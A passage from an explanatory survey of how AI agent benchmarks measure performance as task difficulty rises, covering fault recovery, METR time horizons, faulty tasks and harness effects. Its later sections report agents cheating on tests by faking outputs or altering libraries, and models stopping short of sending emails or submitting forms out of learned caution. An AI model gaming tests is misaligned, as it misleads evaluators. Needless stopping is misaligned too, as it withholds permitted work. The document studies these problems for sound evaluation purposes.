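$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}\, I,$$

where $c$ is the number of tool calls from the fault to the end, $c^*$ is the fewest possible, and $I$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not. An agent that needs eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5, and one that fails has a cost of 1.

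This score also has problems in a sweep. An average of 0.5 could mean that every run took twice as long as necessary or that half the runs were perfect and half failed. Also, $I$ depends on the whole task. If an agent handles the fault well and then makes an unrelated mistake that fails the task, the run gets the same score as a complete failure, so the average can worsen with difficulty even when recovery stays the same. Unrelated failures are common, since even with no faults the models completed only 41.5% to 77% of the tasks.

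Kaynar and colleagues injected each fault at a fixed point in 30 tasks that they graded easy, medium or hard, but they report recovery by fault type and model, not by difficulty. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies the fault rate and the wording of requests. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) raises the chance of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 0.5. With a fixed chance per step, longer tasks tend to have more faults. At 0.1 per step, a three-step task has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and a ten-step task has a 65% chance. A comparison of short and long tasks would therefore not separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of more faults.

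### A proposed recovery sweep

No published study appears to inject the same fault at each level of difficulty while increasing only one source of difficulty. The following is a proposal for such a test.

An agent has to update linked records in a database, and the difficulty parameter is the number of records, from 10 to 80. Each run has exactly one fault, a permanent failure of the main query tool at step 5. A second tool can supply the same data, and the shortest repair takes two steps at every difficulty level. In half of the runs the failed tool returns an error message, and in the other half it keeps returning plausible but wrong values. The evaluator analyses the halves separately because agents often miss faults that produce no error message. In Kraishan's study, agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value,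 and 26.8% of trials with no injected fault.

A second series places the fault halfway through the task, so the agent's history before the fault grows with the task. In the first series, the agent has done the same amount of work before the fault at every level. If recovery gets worse only in the second series, the longer history is the likely cause.

Every agent gets 20 steps after the fault, at every complexity level. A limit on the whole run would give agents less time to recover in longer tasks. ToolMaze allows 25 steps in total, which leaves about 20 spare steps in an average C1 task but only 14 in an average C4 task.

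Each level also needs runs without a fault. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model, but two clean runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. This test would therefore have counted an agent as not recovered in more than a third of cases even when the fault was harmless. A direct check that the agent has replaced the missing data and removed any wrong values would be less noisy and would separate recovery from later, unrelated mistakes.

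With ten faults per level, a fall in the recovery rate from 50% to 30% could be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 faults per level, the standard error is about 7 points.

A broken tool is a convenient fault because the evaluator knows when it starts, but it may not represent the agent's own mistakes. To test those, the evaluator could insert one wrong action into the agent's history at the same step in each fault run and let the agent continue. Runs without a fault would show the number of records at which ordinary accuracy falls. If the share of faults repaired within ten steps began to drop at a clearly lower number of records, recovery would give early warning of the fall in accuracy. Existing data cannot test whether it does.

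## Agent benchmarks and faults in their hardest tasks

A puzzle generator can make the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding a disk, but there is no comparable way to adjust the difficulty of a real software bug. Benchmarks of realistic agent work therefore usually start with a collection of separate tasks and grade their difficulty afterwards, either by the time a skilled person needs or by counting each task's requirements.

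### Human time as a difficulty scale

METR, whose results Dai and Fan compared with counting capacity, has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. The difficulty of a task is the time people take. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR measures a model's success rate on each task and fits a logistic curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

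$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which lie at $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$ on the same curve.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is about 10.7 times the second, so $\beta$ is about 0.58. A constant error rate per minute of human work would give a ratio of 3.1. The table compares the two curves.

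| Human time | Fitted curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

On the fitted curve, success falls from 80% to 20% when tasks become about 115 times longer. With a constant error rate, the same fall would take only a 7-fold increase in length. The slope is therefore very gentle, but the curve pools many kinds of task, which can hide a steep fall within each kind.

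Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. If a model could do every task with a true length of up to four hours and none beyond, its true curve would be a step. But if the recorded times were typically wrong by a factor of three (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale), the model would seem to have an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes instead of four hours.

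A task that takes people a long time may be easy for a model. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, points out that language models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But an interactive text program that people find easy can leave an agent stuck.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, lies in this flat stretch, where a small change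 in ability can change the horizon a lot. The flat stretch may also make the fitted decline in success gentler than the real decline on longer tasks.

### Too few long tasks

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, which is too few to distinguish the two curves in the table. A model with a true success rate of 33% on such tasks would have a 47% chance of solving at most one of the five, and an evaluator could easily mistake that result for a steep fall in performance.

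The shortage also makes the horizons of strong models very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated.

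Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) is METR's next update, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. With no useful designs, the result doesn't show at what difficulty performance breaks down. To find that point, METR would need easier versions of the same job, such as finding the flaw in an existing evaluation.

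METR has also tried a measure that needs no pass mark. It keeps the task fixed and raises the budget to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Every run gives a graded result, so one very hard task can replace a set of long ones. The scale is still rough because the human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model.

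### Counting a task's demands

Instead of timing people, an evaluator can list what makes each task difficult. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, did this for 134 personal-assistant tasks that involve email, calendars, files and other services. The benchmark first appeared in April 2026. It has six complexity factors:

- coordinating several services
- repairing a corrupted or incomplete starting state
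- inferring a goal that the user did not state
- keeping stored knowledge up to date
- coping with changes during the task
- checking that the result is still right after such changes

The team ran 17 models three times on each task. The five best models averaged 0.83 on tasks with no factors and 0.62 on tasks with two. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.55 for the next six models and from 0.61 to 0.43 for the rest. The decline is gradual, though three levels would be too few to reveal a cliff.

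Counting the factors also treats them as equal, although scores were 17.4 points lower on tasks with an unstated goal and 11.6 points lower on tasks with several services. These figures overlap, since a task can have both. For the best models, the combination of factors explained 18.6% of the variation between tasks and the subject area explained 9.6%, so more than 70% remained unexplained.

The repeated runs give direct evidence that tasks with the same label vary widely in difficulty, which flattens the average curve. Kimi K2.7 Code, the model with the highest overall score, passed 54.3% of the medium-difficulty tasks at least once in three runs and 21.7% in all three. If it had the same chance of passing every medium task, it would have passed only about 1% of them in all three runs.

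The difficulty labels are based on the scores of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A task is easy if DeepSeek's average score on it was above 0.7 and hard if it was 0.3 or less. DeepSeek's scores were therefore certain to decline with difficulty, and they fell from 84.6 on easy tasks to 58.0 on medium and 15.2 on hard ones. The labelling may also partly explain Kimi K2.7 Code's decline from 95.6 to 67.3 to 25.9. If a task had an undetected fault, DeepSeek would fail it, it would be labelled hard, and Kimi would fail it too. Three reviewers checked every task, including whether it was solvable, which reduces this risk.

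### Which difficulty labels are usable

In *CLASHarness* (October 2026), Lai, Zhong and colleagues examined the labels in their own benchmark of 600 tasks. In these tasks, an agent receives conflicting reports from other agents, must find out who is right, and often must act on the answer. The "difficulty" field was 3 for every task. Several other fields were also constant, and the type of tool varied only together with the scenario. The team concluded that the best label was the number of checks a solution must pass. The table gives the pooled results of 15 models.

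| Checks per task | Tasks | Passed every check | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 192 | 27.1% | 54.0% |
| 5–6 | 258 | 17.5% | 58.3% |
| 7 or more | 150 | 10.1% | 51.5% |

The pass rate falls by almost two thirds, but the average share of checks passed hardly changes. The number of checks therefore mostly measures how strict the grading is, and an evaluator who uses it as a scale should plot both the pass rate and the average share.

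The length of the reference solution seems to reflect real difficulty better. GPT-6 Astra passed 70.1% of the checks on tasks with a reference solution of 10 or 11 steps, and 58.2% on tasks with 12 or more. But the length depends on which language model generates the task. When the team used a different model to build a second benchmark from the same 20 scenarios, the lengths in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.19.

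### How faulty tasks create a false cliff

Faulty tasks are concentrated among those that no model solves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible to pass because of a fault, and models solve 90% of the other 950. That leaves 95 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones unsolved, so 34% of the unsolved tasks are faulty. If better models solve 98% of the sound tasks, only 19 sound tasks remain unsolved, and the faulty share rises to 72%. Keeping only the tasks that defeat current models when building a benchmark concentrates the faults in the same way.

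If these tasks carry long human times or high difficulty ratings, they can turn a gradual decline into an apparent cliff, as in this invented example:

| Human time | Success on sound tasks | Faulty tasks | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 78% | 5% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 60% | 60% | 24% |

As task length increases from 4 to 16 hours, success on sound tasks falls by 18 points, while measured success falls by 50. In a set with only five 16-hour tasks, three faulty ones would be enough to produce the result in the last row.

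### Tasks that no agent passed

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, looked for such faults in the development record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The September 2026 audit covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of those tasks, 125 had no legitimate pass by any agent.

The record contains three kinds of control run. The first runs the author's own solution and should pass, the second submits nothing and should fail, and the third prompts an agent to pass by any available route, which can expose tests that an agent can cheat. The team used these controls, the logs and the review records to sort the 125 tasks. They asked the questions in a fixed order and gave each task the first label that applied.

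| Finding | Tasks | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| The author's solution fails | 14 | A repair to the solution, the tests or the files |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | 8 | A working environment and new runs |
| The tests can be passed by cheating | 4 | New tests, or removal |
| The author's solution passes and no other fault appears | 78 | Further runs of the author's solution |
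| The evidence that the task is solvable is insufficient | 21 | Proof of a working solution |

Agents scored 0% on both iron-codex and pipeline-tied-weights, but only the iron-codex score is evidence about what they can do. They failed iron-codex in all 33 attempts, with a median of 275,373 output tokens per attempt, although the task author's solution passes. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work.

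Even the 78 tasks without a visible fault may not be hard for the intended reason. For 53 of them, the record contains only one run of the author's solution. The tests may also reject correct solutions that differ from the author's. The sorting involved judgement, and the automatic judges agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 contested runs.

The pass rate alone could not have separated these cases. Among submissions that reviewers rejected, ambiguous tasks had an average pass rate of 17% and broken or unpredictable ones averaged 18%, but a sound, very hard task might have a similar rate.

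For tasks that agents passed at least once, the team measured difficulty by the fewest output tokens used in any successful run. The median was 24,829 for rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for easier ones. Part of this gap may be a statistical effect, because rarely passed tasks have fewer successful runs and the minimum of a small sample tends to be higher. Comparing the same number of successful runs per task would remove this bias.

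### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can be unfair even when the reference solution passes them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents have to fix. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI found faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a successor. That figure is not comparable to the 59.4%, which covers only problems selected for frequent failure.

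OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. A model that memorized the original repair could pass a test that rejects every other correct repair, so passing a flawed test may reflect memorization.

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) suggests checking for this fault by temporarily adding hints to the instructions and naming the method to use. If a well-guided agent then passes, the tests are fair at least for that method, and the difficulty lay in choosing it. If the agent still fails, the tests need a closer look. Trying several correct solutions would be a stronger check, since an agent that follows the named method may pass tests that accept only that method.

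### Clerical difficulty and missing facts

A task can also be hard because its output format is complicated, which Bercovich calls clerical difficulty. An agent may solve an accounting problem correctly but fail because it wrote a dollar sign in a field that should contain only a number. Correct formatting matters in practice, but it is a different ability from accounting.

Clerical errors can easily become more likely as tasks grow, because a longer form has more fields to get wrong, even for an agent whose accounting is perfect. To separate clerical skill from accounting skill, an evaluator can grade each answer twice, once strictly and once after a program has corrected harmless differences in format. The evaluator could also give the agent a program to check its format before submitting. If the drop in scores on larger tasks disappears under either condition, clerical errors caused it.

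Some task writers make tasks harder by removing information from the instructions until models fail. Bercovich recommends restoring a disputed fact and rerunning the task. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew or guessed that one fact. The same wrong answer from many agents is also suspicious, because they may all be following a reasonable reading of the instructions that the writer did not intend.

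A task prompt can also omit permission to act. Long and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 sometimes identified the right action but stopped before sending an email or submitting a form, which the researchers attribute to cautious behaviour learned in training. Adding explicit permission to the prompt would show how much of the low score comes from caution.

Another of Bercovich's checks applies to all these faults. The task's author states in advance which part should be difficult, and a reviewer reads the failed runs to see whether they failed at that part. If a task is supposed to test database design but every run fails while installing a package, its score is weak evidence of skill at database design.

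### Cheating on hard tasks

Cheating has the opposite effect of a broken test, because it can make an agent seem to succeed at levels beyond its ability. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which more than 15% of tasks were open to cheating. Some agents faked the expected output, and others altered the standard software libraries. In its January 2026 revision, METR changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on, had confusing descriptions, or contained scoring errors.

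When a model cheats on some runs, its score depends on how the evaluator counts them. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 for this reason. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at a difficult level, of which 6 are honest successes, 6 are honest failures and 8 involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time could therefore lie below, at or above this level.

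None of the three rates measures how often the agent can solve the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a rate if the agent could have solved some of those tasks properly, and leaving out the runs where it cheated gives too high a rate if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. It is better to close the loophole and repeat the runs. Bercovich warns that this fix can make a task impossible, so the evaluator also has to rerun the reference solution.

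### The software around the model

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, returns their results and controls how much of the earlier work remains in the model's context. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

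Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, since the standard harness is the same for every provider. But anyone who had seen only that score might have concluded that the model could not solve the remaining environments. To check for this, evaluators can rerun the levels around an apparent break with a second harness. If the break moves, it depends on the harness as well as the model.

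Step limits can have a similar effect. In *CLASHarness*, most models could take at most 20 steps per task. As in ToolMaze, longer tasks leave fewer spare steps. The shortest known solution leaves 13 on the shortest tasks but only two on the longest, so an agent that explores a lot may run out of steps on longer tasks and seem unable to handle them.

Lai and colleagues varied the limit to measure this effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of the tasks with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. Claude Opus 5 rarely used all 20 steps and gained less than 2 points from a higher limit. Gemini's score at 20 steps therefore depended as much on how few steps it used as on whether it could do the tasks. Raising the limit until the results stop changing removes this artefact, and 40 steps were nearly enough for Gemini.
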